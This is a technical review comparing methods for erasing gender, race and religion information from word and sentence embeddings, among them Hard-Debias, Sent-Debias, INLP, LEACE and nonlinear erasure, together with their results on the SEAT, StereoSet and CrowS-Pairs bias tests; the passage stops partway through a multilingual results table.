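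They also edited every layer, so a direction that fits a new prompt badly at one layer could still remove the signal at many others. Their models were larger, with 12 to 27 billion parameters compared with two or three billion, and larger models may represent race more generally. Finally, they moved activations to a midpoint instead of erasing the subspace.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is still unknown. The estimation method seems the most likely, because poor transfer is a typical symptom of overfitting. Like Karvonen and Marks's approach, Sent-Debias does not train on any decision, since it uses PCA on sentence pairs. But it subtracts only once, at the end of the encoder, so no later edit can correct a poor fit. Success in these hiring tests shows that one set of directions was close enough, across the prompts tested, for repeated edits to work, but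 it does not prove that race has the same direction in every prompt.

### What else lies along the direction

Even a stable direction may capture more than bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how much the gender direction contributes to the similarity between two words. They removed the direction from both word vectors, rescaled them to length 1 and computed the share of the similarity that disappeared. This share was 67% for "softball" and "receptionist", so most of their similarity seems to come from a shared association with women. It was 35% for "softball" and "waitress", and −1% for "softball" and "pitcher", which are close because softball has pitchers. In these examples, the direction separates gender associations from other associations rather well. The remaining 33% for "receptionist" could be legitimate similarity or gender information in other directions.

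The direction captures factual gender as well as stereotypes, as the earlier experiments with "matriarch" and "king" showed. In languages like Spanish and French, it may also capture grammatical gender. When Xiao and Li removed a grammatical gender direction estimated only from templates with inanimate nouns, the gap between male and female occupation words shrank by 8% to 24%, depending on the model. Grammatical and human gender therefore overlap, and removing a bias direction estimated from Spanish sentence pairs will probably remove some grammatical gender too.

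Different social attributes can also overlap, particularly when the user removes many directions. In the face images, removing five race directions lowered the race probe's accuracy from 71% to 27% and left the gender probe's at 95%. Removing five more lowered race accuracy only to 19%, but gender accuracy fell to 68%. The tradeoff was worse for age, where removing the second five directions lowered age accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while gender accuracy fell from 94% to 55% and race accuracy from 70% to 31%.

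## What can still be recovered after the projection

Gender can remain in directions other than the one subtracted. In the best-known demonstration, *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that single words keep most of their stereotypical associations after Hard-Debias. Several later studies have repeated their tests.

### Stereotypes that survive Hard-Debias

Gonen and Goldberg compared the Google News vectors before and after Hard-Debias. They kept 26,189 common words, leaving out those gendered by definition, such as "mother". They labelled each word male or female according to its original component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Since Hard-Debias removes the gender direction from all these words, any trace of the labels in the debiased vectors must come from other directions.

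One test used the 500 words with the strongest male lean and the 500 with the strongest female lean. A clustering algorithm split these words into two groups without seeing the male and female labels. The groups matched the labels for 99.9% of words before debiasing and 92.5% after.

In another test, they took the 5,000 most gendered words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and had it predict the labels of the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. Debiasing reduced its accuracy only from 98.25% to 88.88%. Vargas and Cotterell's similar test, described earlier, gave 70.2% after linear debiasing. The exact figure therefore depends on the set-up, but both results are far above the 50% expected from guessing.

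Hard-Debias leaves so much bias behind because removing one dimension out of 300 barely changes how similar most words are to each other. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A profession's original gender lean correlated with its number of male-leaning neighbours at 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program such as a résumé classifier could learn to favour some male-leaning words and extend that preference to others without ever seeing a pronoun.

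Some of this leftover structure isn't bias. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out that "chemist" may keep male-leaning neighbours because those neighbours are other scientific professions. The tests can't distinguish a stereotype from a shared topic, so a method that brought every score down to chance would probably also have to remove some ordinary meaning.

Training new vectors did not solve the problem either. GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe, concentrates gender in the last entry of each vector so that users can delete that entry. In Gonen and Goldberg's tests, a classifier still predicted the labels of GN-GloVe words with 96.53% accuracy.

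### A theorem about the chosen pairs

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that projection removes bias from word vectors. Their theorem uses a much narrower definition of bias than Gonen and Goldberg do, so the two results need not conflict.

Let $M_{w,x}$ be a statistic of how often the words $w$ and $x$ occur together. GloVe and one form of word2vec approximate it by the dot product of the vector for $w$ and a second vector for $x$, called its context vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues call $w$ unbiased with respect to a pair such as he–she if $M_{w,\text{he}} = M_{w,\text{she}}$. They assume that the approximation is exact and that each word's context vector is its ordinary vector times a constant $\lambda$. Then

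$$M_{w,\text{he}} - M_{w,\text{she}} = \lambda\, w \cdot (\text{he} - \text{she}).$$

Projecting out the difference between "he" and "she" makes the right-hand side zero, so the debiased vector is the one $w$ would have if the corpus associated it equally with both pronouns.

With several pairs, the proof requires removing every direction that their differences span, up to ten for ten pairs. It also requires that users do not rescale the vectors to length 1 first. Bolukbasi and colleagues met neither condition when they applied Hard-Debias, because they rescaled the vectors and removed only the top principal component.

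Even when the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the chosen pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that debiasing with man–woman guarantees nothing about policeman–policewoman, whose difference may point in another direction, and they suggest that this may explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters. Clustering also depends on similarities between neutral words, such as $M_{\text{nurse},\text{receptionist}}$, which the theorem does not limit, so the theorem and the clustering result can both be true of the same vectors.

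The theorem offers little support for Sent-Debias because BERT does not learn its sentence vectors by approximating a table of word counts. Also, the differences within thousands of sentence pairs would probably span all 768 dimensions, so removing everything they span would leave nothing of the vector.

### The condition for linear erasure

Linear erasure provides a more useful guarantee, one that covers all linear probes. It holds exactly when all groups have the same average vector, and *LEACE* proves both directions of this equivalence.

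A linear probe gives each vector $h$ a score $b + w \cdot h$, and training adjusts $b$ and $w$ to minimize the average loss, a measure of error. The usual loss functions are convex, so the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. If men and women have the same average vector $\mu$, both groups have the average score $b + w \cdot \mu$, and the probe can't do better than giving everyone that score.

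Now suppose the averages differ. Take a logistic regression probe with $w = 0$ that predicts the same probability $p$ of "man" for everyone, where $p$ is the actual share of men. The gradient of the average loss with respect to $w$ is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_m - \mu_f),$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\mu_f$ are the average vectors for men and women. Since this is not zero, a small step in the direction $\mu_m - \mu_f$ lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess. Equal averages are therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

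For two groups, removing the average difference is enough, but this is guaranteed only for the data used to compute the averages. The averages will differ slightly in a new sample, so a probe may find a weak signal.

### Swapped words and natural text

Sent-Debias estimates its direction from sentence pairs that differ only in the group word. In natural text, sentences about men and women also differ in occupation, topic and style, and a probe trained on natural text can use all of these differences.

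He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, separate the two parts of the difference between group averages. Suppose the text describes only engineers and nurses, and changing "she" to "he" always adds the same vector $d$. Let $m_e$ and $m_n$ be the midpoints between the male and female versions for each occupation, and let $\pi_m$ and $\pi_f$ be the shares of engineers among men and among women. Then

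$$\mu_m - \mu_f = d + (\pi_m - \pi_f)(m_e - m_n).$$

Swapped pairs give $d$, but linear erasure requires removing the whole right-hand side. The second term is zero only if engineering is equally common among men and women or the two occupations have the same midpoint.

Suppose the first entry of each vector records the pronoun and the second records the occupation. Half of the sentences are about men, 80% of whom are engineers, and the other half are about women, 80% of whom are nurses. The swap difference is $(2, 0)$, but the difference between the averages is $(2, 2.4)$. After either projection, the vectors lie on a single line, and the last two columns give their positions on it.

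| Sentence about | Share of sentences | Original vector | After removing the swap direction | After removing the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male engineer | 40% | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.51 |
| female engineer | 10% | (−1, 2) | 2 | 2.05 |
| male nurse | 10% | (1, −2) | −2 | −2.05 |
| female nurse | 40% | (−1, −2) | −2 | −0.51 |

Removing the swap direction, as Sent-Debias would, gives the male and female versions of each sentence the same representation. But the average is still 1.2 for men and −1.2 for women, and a linear probe that predicts "man" for every engineer is right 80% of the time.

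Removing the average difference brings the averages for men and women to zero, so a logistic regression probe learns nothing about gender. But among engineers, men are still at 0.51 and women at 2.05, so anyone who knows the occupation can tell the gender. A threshold at zero also separates engineers from nurses, and guessing gender from occupation is right 80% of the time. Linear erasure allows this because it concerns the probe's average loss, not the accuracy of a hand-picked threshold. Female engineers and male nurses lie four times as far from zero as the typical cases, so their errors cancel out any gain during training.

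He and colleagues prove that whenever gender and occupation are associated, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each occupation while keeping a linear signal of occupation. This follows from the formula above, because equal averages within each occupation mean $d = 0$, and the remaining term is zero only if the association or the difference between occupations disappears.

The same problem also appeared in real data, although with images. In vectors for chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

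The better direction to remove therefore depends on the purpose. The swap direction is right if a decision should stay the same when someone changes "she" to "he". To prevent a linear probe from predicting gender from the vector, the user needs to remove the average difference in natural text instead. Unlike in the example, real biographies of male and female nurses may also differ in style or in the achievements they mention. Swapping pronouns leaves those differences in place, so Sent-Debias does not guarantee equal averages even within one occupation.

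### INLP

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out its direction until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group. They tested it on GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds. The words still formed male and female clusters after Hard-Debias, but not after INLP.

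They also compared learned directions with directions from word pairs. A linear classifier reached 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% after removing the ten differences within Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs. Much of the gender information therefore remains even when the user removes all ten word-pair directions rather than only the top principal component. INLP had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of labels that the test used. Still, the result fits the numerical example, since thousands of labelled words reveal associations that do not appear in the difference between "he" and "she". The experiment used word vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about sentences.

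INLP can need many rounds. For BERT vectors of biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, which remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. They trained each classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can remain predictable among nurses, for example, even when it is not predictable across the whole dataset.

### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replace these rounds with a single projection that removes the difference between the group averages. On the same GloVe words, this reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, whereas INLP needed 14 rounds to reach a similar level.

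INLP is slower because a classifier's direction usually differs from the difference between the group averages. A support vector machine, for instance, chooses its boundary mainly from the points closest to the other group. Points deep inside each group barely affect the boundary, though they largely determine the average.

INLP's extra projections also change more of the information unrelated to gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and found that mean projection changed 8 of these 120 neighbours, while INLP changed 43. INLP raised the vectors' correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection followed by 34 random projections reached 0.478 on average, so the improvement comes mostly from reducing the number of dimensions and has little to do with gender.

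A few outliers can pull one group's mean away from most of the group. The projection then equalises the means but may leave most of the points easy to separate. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose using a kind of multidimensional median instead, and prove a guarantee on the number of classification errors when it is used. Because this median takes too much computation in high dimensions, they recommend the mean in practice.

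### LEACE

LEACE also equalises the group averages, but it changes the vectors as little as possible. It first whitens the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, then applies the projection and reverses the rescaling.

For two groups, the difference from mean projection is easy to see in the formulas. Let $\delta = \mu_m - \mu_f$, let $\mu$ be the overall average and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors, which must be invertible here. Then

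$$\hat h_{\text{mean}} = h - \frac{\delta^\top h}{\delta^\top \delta}\,\delta, \qquad \hat h_{\text{LEACE}} = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\,\delta.$$

Mean projection and LEACE both move each vector along $\delta$, and they differ only in how far they move it. LEACE accounts for how much the vectors vary in each direction for reasons unrelated to the group. In the example with engineers and nurses, the mean squared distance moved is 3.95 for mean projection and 2.44 for LEACE.

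This matters less if the user then trains a new linear classifier. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that such a classifier makes the same predictions after either method, as long as its training adds no penalty on large weights. With a penalty, or with a classifier that stays fixed, the predictions generally differ. (Their own method uses this freedom to preserve information about a chosen task.)

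*LEACE* tested its own method on BERT's first-token vectors for short biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE, which trains a projection against a classifier, came close to this result, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster. INLP did not erase gender as well with a similarly small change to the vectors.

LEACE and INLP differed more on an attribute with more groups. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

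### Why a nonlinear probe still succeeds

Linear erasure makes the averages of the two distributions equal, but the distributions can still differ in other ways. In the last column of the engineers and nurses table, the order from lowest to highest is male nurses, female nurses, male engineers and female engineers. Gender alternates in this order, so a probe with three thresholds can predict it perfectly. A linear probe has only one threshold, but even a small neural network can learn three.

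Real word vectors show the same weakness. Ravfogel and colleagues and Haghighatkhah and colleagues both trained a neural network with one hidden layer to predict gender from the debiased GloVe vectors:

| Method | Directions removed | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 35 | 49.3% | 85.0% |
| Mean projection | 1 | 50.6% | 81.6% |

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. For both methods, the linear probe performs at chance, while the neural network is more than 80% accurate. Nonlinear probes can fail too. After INLP, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used, performed no better than chance on vectors from which the neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

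*LEACE* conjectures that, in general, it is infeasible to stop every nonlinear probe from recovering gender without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain gender in encrypted form, which would make it extremely hard to find and therefore hard to remove.

### Nonlinear erasure

Recent methods try to make the two groups' entire distributions match. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which still uses a projection but removes many more directions. It searches for a subspace in which the vectors for men and women have the same distribution. It measures the mismatch by comparing distances between vectors from the same group with distances between vectors from different groups. With unlimited data, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD works better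 when a version of LEACE first equalises the two groups' averages.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) uses an autoencoder instead of a projection. The encoder converts each language-model vector into a new vector $z$, and the decoder has to reconstruct the original from $z$ and the gender label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, $z$ does not need to contain gender, and training penalises any statistical dependence between $z$ and the label. The reconstruction task trains the encoder to keep all the other information in the original vector.

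Both studies tested their methods on BERT vectors for biographies of people in 28 professions. They measured how well a probe predicts gender (lower is better) and how well a classifier predicts the profession (higher is better). FaRM, KRaM and Obliviator are earlier nonlinear methods.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
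| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, trained with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |
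| Random baseline | 53.5% | 33.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |

Hiding gender from nonlinear probes now seems to reduce profession accuracy considerably less than before, though the comparison is rough because each of the two studies trained its own probes. LEOPARD lost 14.5 percentage points of profession accuracy to bring the gender probe down to about 56%, while the autoencoder lost about six, measured against the same starting point.

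Saillenfest and Lemberger also estimated how much information a probe needs to learn gender, and this measure ranks the methods differently than accuracy does. The estimate was 2.7 thousand bits for the original vectors, 192 to 194 thousand for LEOPARD, 212 thousand for KRaM and 237 thousand for FaRM. By this measure, the two older methods, KRaM and FaRM, hide gender better than LEOPARD, but they also reduce profession accuracy more than LEOPARD does with 150 dimensions.

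The autoencoder also removed gender information from newer models' vectors, though less completely for LLaMA-3.2-1B. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the probe's accuracy was about 57% for gender and 76% for profession. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, it was 63% for gender and about 81% for profession.

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is independent of gender, then $z$ contains no information about gender and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of gender, which is not true of biographies in which most nurses are women. If $z$ identifies the nurses, anyone can guess that they are probably women, so $z$ can't keep all information about occupation and also hide gender completely. In simulations, small violations of the assumption caused only small losses.

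The encoder also outputs vectors in a new space, so any classifier trained on the original BERT vectors would need retraining. Sent-Debias keeps its edited vectors in the original space, so an existing classifier can still process them.

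## Whether bias test scores fall

Most studies of Sent-Debias run a published bias test before and after the projection and see whether the score falls. They do not check whether a probe can still recover gender from the vectors. The usual tests are SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. All three are intrinsic measures, which means they measure bias in the model itself and not in its decisions on a task such as sorting job applications. Gender scores on BERT usually fall. Results for race and religion, and for other models, are mixed, and many of the changes are smaller than the margin of error.

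### How the three tests work

SEAT, introduced earlier, compares the vectors of short template sentences. One of its gender tests uses sentences with male names ($A$), female names ($B$), career words ($X$) and family words ($Y$). For each sentence $t$ containing a name, the test computes how much closer it is to career than to family:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\cos(t, x) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\cos(t, y).$$

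The effect size is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the name sentences:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\, s(a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\, s(b)}{\operatorname{std}_{t \in A \cup B}\, s(t)}.$$

Suppose two male sentences have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two female sentences have 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation of all four is 0.045, and $d$ is about 1.8. The maximum is 2 when the groups are the same size. A positive score means the association follows the stereotype, and a negative score means it goes against the stereotype.

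Because of the division, $d$ does not depend on the overall size of the associations. If a projection shrank all four to a tenth of their size, $d$ would still be 1.8. The score measures how cleanly the associations separate the groups, so tiny associations left after debiasing can still produce a large effect size.

Each of the six gender tests relates either names or general terms like "man" and "she" to one of three contrasts: career versus family, mathematics versus the arts, or science versus the arts. Researchers usually report the average of the six absolute scores. To judge significance, they shuffle the sentences between the groups many times and count how often a shuffle produces an equally large difference.

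StereoSet tests a model's predictions instead of its sentence vectors. One item is "our housekeeper is" followed by a blank, which can be filled with "Mexican" (the stereotype), "American" (the anti-stereotype) or "computer" (nonsense). The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. The nonsense option checks whether the model still predicts sensible words.

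CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In one pair, the first sentence says that people who live in trailers are alcoholics, and the second says the same of people who live in mansions. The score is again the percentage of pairs for which the model rates the stereotypical sentence as more likely.

Researchers calculate that preference in different ways. The test's original method compares the probability of the words the two sentences share. Meade and colleagues instead hide the words that differ and compare the probabilities of "trailers" and "mansions", because they were concerned that the original method might be poorly calibrated. Their version partly reflects which word is more common, so scores from the two methods are not interchangeable.

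### The original results

Liang and colleagues (2020) reduced pretrained BERT's average SEAT score from 0.354 to 0.256. Five of the six scores moved closer to zero. The sixth, which relates general gender terms to career and family, went from 0.108 to −0.437, so a weak stereotype became a stronger association in the opposite direction.

They gave an average only for pretrained BERT, but their individual scores allow the same calculation for the other encoders:

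| Encoder | Average before | Average after | Scores closer to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 0.35 | 0.26 | 5 of 6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on film reviews (SST-2) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 3 of 6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 2 of 6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on question answering (QNLI) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 4 of 6 |
| ELMo | 0.35 | 0.33 | 4 of 6 |

In practice, people would use the fine-tuned versions, and on these the method did no better than chance, with nine of the 18 scores moving closer to zero and nine moving further away. After fine-tuning on SST-2, 84% of the total reduction comes from one test, whose score went from 1.153 to −0.755. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the score on the test relating gender terms to science and the arts rose from −0.087 to 0.716.

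Liang and colleagues conclude that their method reduces bias on the majority of tests. Of the 30 gender scores, 18 improved. That is a majority, but 30 coin tosses would give at least 18 heads about 18% of the time. The paper also reports conflicting scores for pretrained BERT on the test relating gender terms to mathematics and the arts, with 0.542 in the text and 0.253 in the table.

"Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations" also compares Sent-Debias with debiasing individual word vectors and averaging them into a sentence vector. This gave a mean bias score of 0.565 with FastText word vectors and 0.861 with BERT's token vectors, both worse than BERT without debiasing. These high scores may come from the averaging, because Sent-Debias was applied to BERT's pooled output instead, and the comparison includes no scores for the averaged vectors before debiasing. Meade and colleagues, who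 average BERT's token vectors, measured 0.620 before any debiasing, compared with 0.354 for the pooled output of the same model.

For religion, Liang and colleagues measured bias with mean average cosine (MAC), a score from 0 to 2 where 1 is ideal. Sent-Debias improved the score from 0.035 to 0.379 for pretrained BERT, from 1.200 to 1.000 for BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, and from 0.243 to 0.757 for BERT fine-tuned on CoLA.

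MAC is a poor measure of stereotyping, so these apparently large gains are weak evidence that stereotyping fell. It is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between sentences about the religions and sentences with words such as "violent" or "greedy". A score of 0.035 means that almost all of these vectors point in nearly the same direction, whatever the religion. Removing a component that they all share would bring the score closer to 1 without making the religions any more alike. The score would also be a perfect 1 if one religion had an average distance of 0.8 and another 1.2, despite the difference between them.

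### The comparison by Meade and colleagues

The following year, Meade and colleagues tested five methods on gender, race and religion, using BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. Besides Sent-Debias, they included INLP and three methods that do not project anything out:

- Data swapping continues the model's pretraining on Wikipedia text in which group words have been exchanged, for 2,000 training steps.
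- Dropout also continues pretraining, while switching off more of the network's units at random than usual.
- Self-Debias works at prediction time. It puts a sentence in front of the input announcing that the text discriminates against people because of their gender, notes which words become more likely, and lowers the probability of those words in the normal output.

Self-Debias leaves the vectors unchanged, so SEAT cannot measure its effect. Dropout mostly scored close to data swapping, so the tables below leave it out. These are the average SEAT scores, where lower is better:

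| Bias and model | No debiasing | Sent-Debias | INLP | Data swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 | 0.722 |
| Gender, GPT-2 | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.119 | 0.480 |
| Race, BERT | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.569 |
| Race, GPT-2 | 0.448 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.139 |
| Religion, BERT | 0.492 | 0.439 | 0.460 | 0.339 |
| Religion, GPT-2 | 0.376 | 0.547 | 0.375 | 0.138 |

Sent-Debias also lowered the average gender bias score on ALBERT (0.623 to 0.352) and RoBERTa (0.940 to 0.846). INLP did better on gender for all four models, perhaps because it projects out the directions used by many classifiers, 80 for each BERT-like model and ten for GPT-2. Data swapping worsened the gender scores on three of the four models but was the best method for race and religion in this table.

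The individual gender scores for BERT show a pattern that the average hides:

| SEAT test | Before | After Sent-Debias | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career and family | 0.931 | 0.350 | −0.581 |
| Terms, career and family | 0.090 | −0.298 | −0.388 |
| Terms, mathematics and arts | −0.124 | −0.626 | −0.502 |
| Names, mathematics and arts | 0.937 | 0.458 | −0.479 |
| Terms, science and arts | 0.783 | 0.413 | −0.370 |
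| Names, science and arts | 0.858 | 0.462 | −0.396 |

All six scores fell by roughly the same amount, whatever their starting value. Large stereotypical associations shrank, but scores already near zero became clearly negative. All six of Liang and colleagues' scores for pretrained BERT also fell, though less evenly.

The gender direction probably contributes a stereotypical association to every test, while other directions contribute an opposite one in some tests. In the test of gender terms with mathematics and the arts, the two contributions seem to have nearly cancelled before debiasing, and removing the gender direction left only the opposite one. A score near zero can therefore result from two strong associations that cancel. This explanation is approximate, because the projection also changes the lengths of the vectors and the standard deviation in the formula.

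GPT-2's increase from 0.113 to 0.251 is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because none of its six scores was statistically significant before or after Sent-Debias. Meade and colleagues cite the lack of significant bias in the original model as a reason to doubt SEAT. GPT-2 also has a higher gender bias score than BERT on StereoSet but a lower one on SEAT.

For race, the average scores changed little in both models. In BERT, none of the seven scores moved by more than 0.03, so the direction that Meade and colleagues estimated from colour words and place names apparently had little to do with the associations in the tests. In GPT-2, some scores changed a lot, but the rises and falls largely offset each other. One score fell from 1.060 to 0.403, while another rose from 0.431 to 0.922.

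The next table gives the percentage of items for which each model preferred the stereotype. Closer to 50 is better.

| Test, bias and model | No debiasing | Sent-Debias | INLP | Data swapping | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender, BERT | 60.28 | 59.37 | 57.25 | 59.61 | 59.34 |
| StereoSet, gender, GPT-2 | 62.65 | 56.05 | 60.17 | 64.02 | 60.84 |
| StereoSet, race, BERT | 57.03 | 57.78 | 57.29 | 56.73 | 54.30 |
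| StereoSet, race, GPT-2 | 58.90 | 56.43 | 58.96 | 57.31 | 57.33 |
| StereoSet, religion, BERT | 59.70 | 58.73 | 60.31 | 58.37 | 57.26 |
| StereoSet, religion, GPT-2 | 63.26 | 59.62 | 63.95 | 63.55 | 60.45 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender, BERT | 57.25 | 52.29 | 51.15 | 56.11 | 52.29 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender, GPT-2 | 56.87 | 56.11 | 53.44 | 56.87 | 56.11 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race, BERT | 62.33 | 62.72 | 67.96 | 56.70 | 56.70 |
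| CrowS-Pairs, race, GPT-2 | 59.69 | 55.43 | 59.69 | 60.66 | 53.29 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion, BERT | 62.86 | 63.81 | 60.95 | 60.00 | 56.19 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion, GPT-2 | 62.86 | 35.24 | 61.90 | 51.43 | 58.10 |

Self-Debias improved all twelve scores, Sent-Debias and data swapping each improved eight, and INLP improved six. Meade and colleagues call Self-Debias the strongest method, but it only changes which words a model predicts, so someone who feeds sentence vectors to a classifier cannot use it.

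Sent-Debias made its largest StereoSet improvement on gender in GPT-2, where the bias score fell from 62.65 to 56.05. The same edit roughly doubled GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so some of the improvement may come from generally worse predictions.

In the table's last and strangest result, Sent-Debias lowered GPT-2's preference for the religious stereotype from 62.86% of pairs to 35.24%, which is further from 50%. Meade and colleagues suggest that such swings occur because the test has only 105 religion pairs. That explains BERT's rise of 0.95 points, which is a single pair, but not GPT-2's fall from 66 stereotypical choices to 37. A model choosing at random would make about 52, give or take 5, so 37 indicates a real preference for the anti-stereotype. Because the projection acts on GPT-2's last hidden state, it probably made some religious words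 more likely than others.

### Newer tests with margins of error

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, repeated much of this comparison and reported margins of error. Their own method edits a model's weights. It takes sentences in which a name determines a hidden pronoun and computes the weight changes that would make "she" or "he" more likely. A small network compresses these changes into a single number for gender and learns to turn that number back into an edit of the weights.

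One study tested Sent-Debias and other methods on seven models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. It calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score from 1,000 random resamples of the model's predictions.

For unmodified BERT, the average SEAT score for gender was 0.61 ± 0.29 and the StereoSet score was 61.24 ± 1.89. In earlier tests by Meade and colleagues, Sent-Debias lowered BERT's scores by 0.186 and 0.91, both less than these margins of error. The 6.59-point StereoSet reduction for GPT-2 is much larger than BERT's margin. Drechsel and Herbold conclude that the benefits of existing methods look less clear than earlier work suggested. For race and religion, no method improved SEAT scores significantly.

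An improvement counts as significant here only if the two confidence intervals do not overlap. This is a strict standard, and an improvement that fails it may still be real. The original and debiased models are tested on the same questions, so comparing their results question by question could detect smaller effects.

Consistency across models is another kind of evidence, and here Sent-Debias does better. Drechsel and Herbold ranked the methods for each model on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and averaged the ranks over StereoSet and SEAT:

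| Method | Average rank for gender |
|---|---|
| GRADIEND combined with INLP | 0.88 |
| INLP | 0.67 |
| GRADIEND combined with Sent-Debias | 0.64 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.60 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 |
| Data swapping | 0.44 |
| Self-Debias (StereoSet only) | 0.41 |
| LEACE | 0.36 |
| No debiasing | 0.17 |

For religion, Sent-Debias had an average rank of 0.64, compared with 0.33 for the unmodified models. Its gender scores also tend to be better than those of an unmodified model, even when the difference in any one model could be chance. But ranks don't measure the size of an improvement, so a method that reliably produces tiny improvements can rank highly.

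LEACE ranks well below Sent-Debias, despite its guarantee of linear erasure. Removing gender information and lowering bias scores are evidently different achievements.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (January 2026) applied Sent-Debias to BERT and to two models trained on about 100 million words, far less text than BERT's training corpus. It averaged StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs into one bias score because the two tests correlate only moderately. Sent-Debias lowered the gender score in all three models, though its effect on their grammar and world knowledge varied. INLP also reduced bias when applied to gender, but not when applied to race.

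### Other languages

Reusens and colleagues (2023) tested whether debiasing in one language carries over to others in mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT. According to Zhou and Lu, the methods reduced bias and Sent-Debias did best. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* says the same study found limited transfer between languages. Both descriptions can be true if Sent-Debias was the best of several methods that transferred poorly.

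In an April 2025 study, Zhou and Lu machine-translated 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items into Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai. They concluded that Sent-Debias, data swapping and dropout all transfer from English to the other languages. They measured how much the probability of the shared words changes when the group word changes, ignoring the direction of the change, rather than counting stereotypical preferences. They then divided by the typical size of the model's scores to make different models comparable.

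A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half of the pairs and the anti-stereotype in the other half gets a perfect 50 on the usual CrowS-Pairs measure but a high bias score on Zhou and Lu's. Their score therefore measures sensitivity to group words, which includes stereotyping but also other effects of changing a word.

A low score can also mean that the model does not understand the language. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that does not officially support Thai, scored 26.40 in Chinese and 12.96 in Thai. Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to poor comprehension.

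The other multilingual study, from August 2025, applied Sent-Debias to Aya-expanse-8B in English, French, German and Dutch. It used samples of 40 CrowS-Pairs items and measured how far the model's score was from 50, averaged over gender, race and religion. The bias direction came from English text. In a second version, an autoencoder first mapped the sentence vectors into a 128-dimensional space where translations of the same sentence lie close together, and the projection took place in that space.

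| Test language | No debiasing | Sent-Debias, original space | Sent-Debias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 11.39 | 10.00 |
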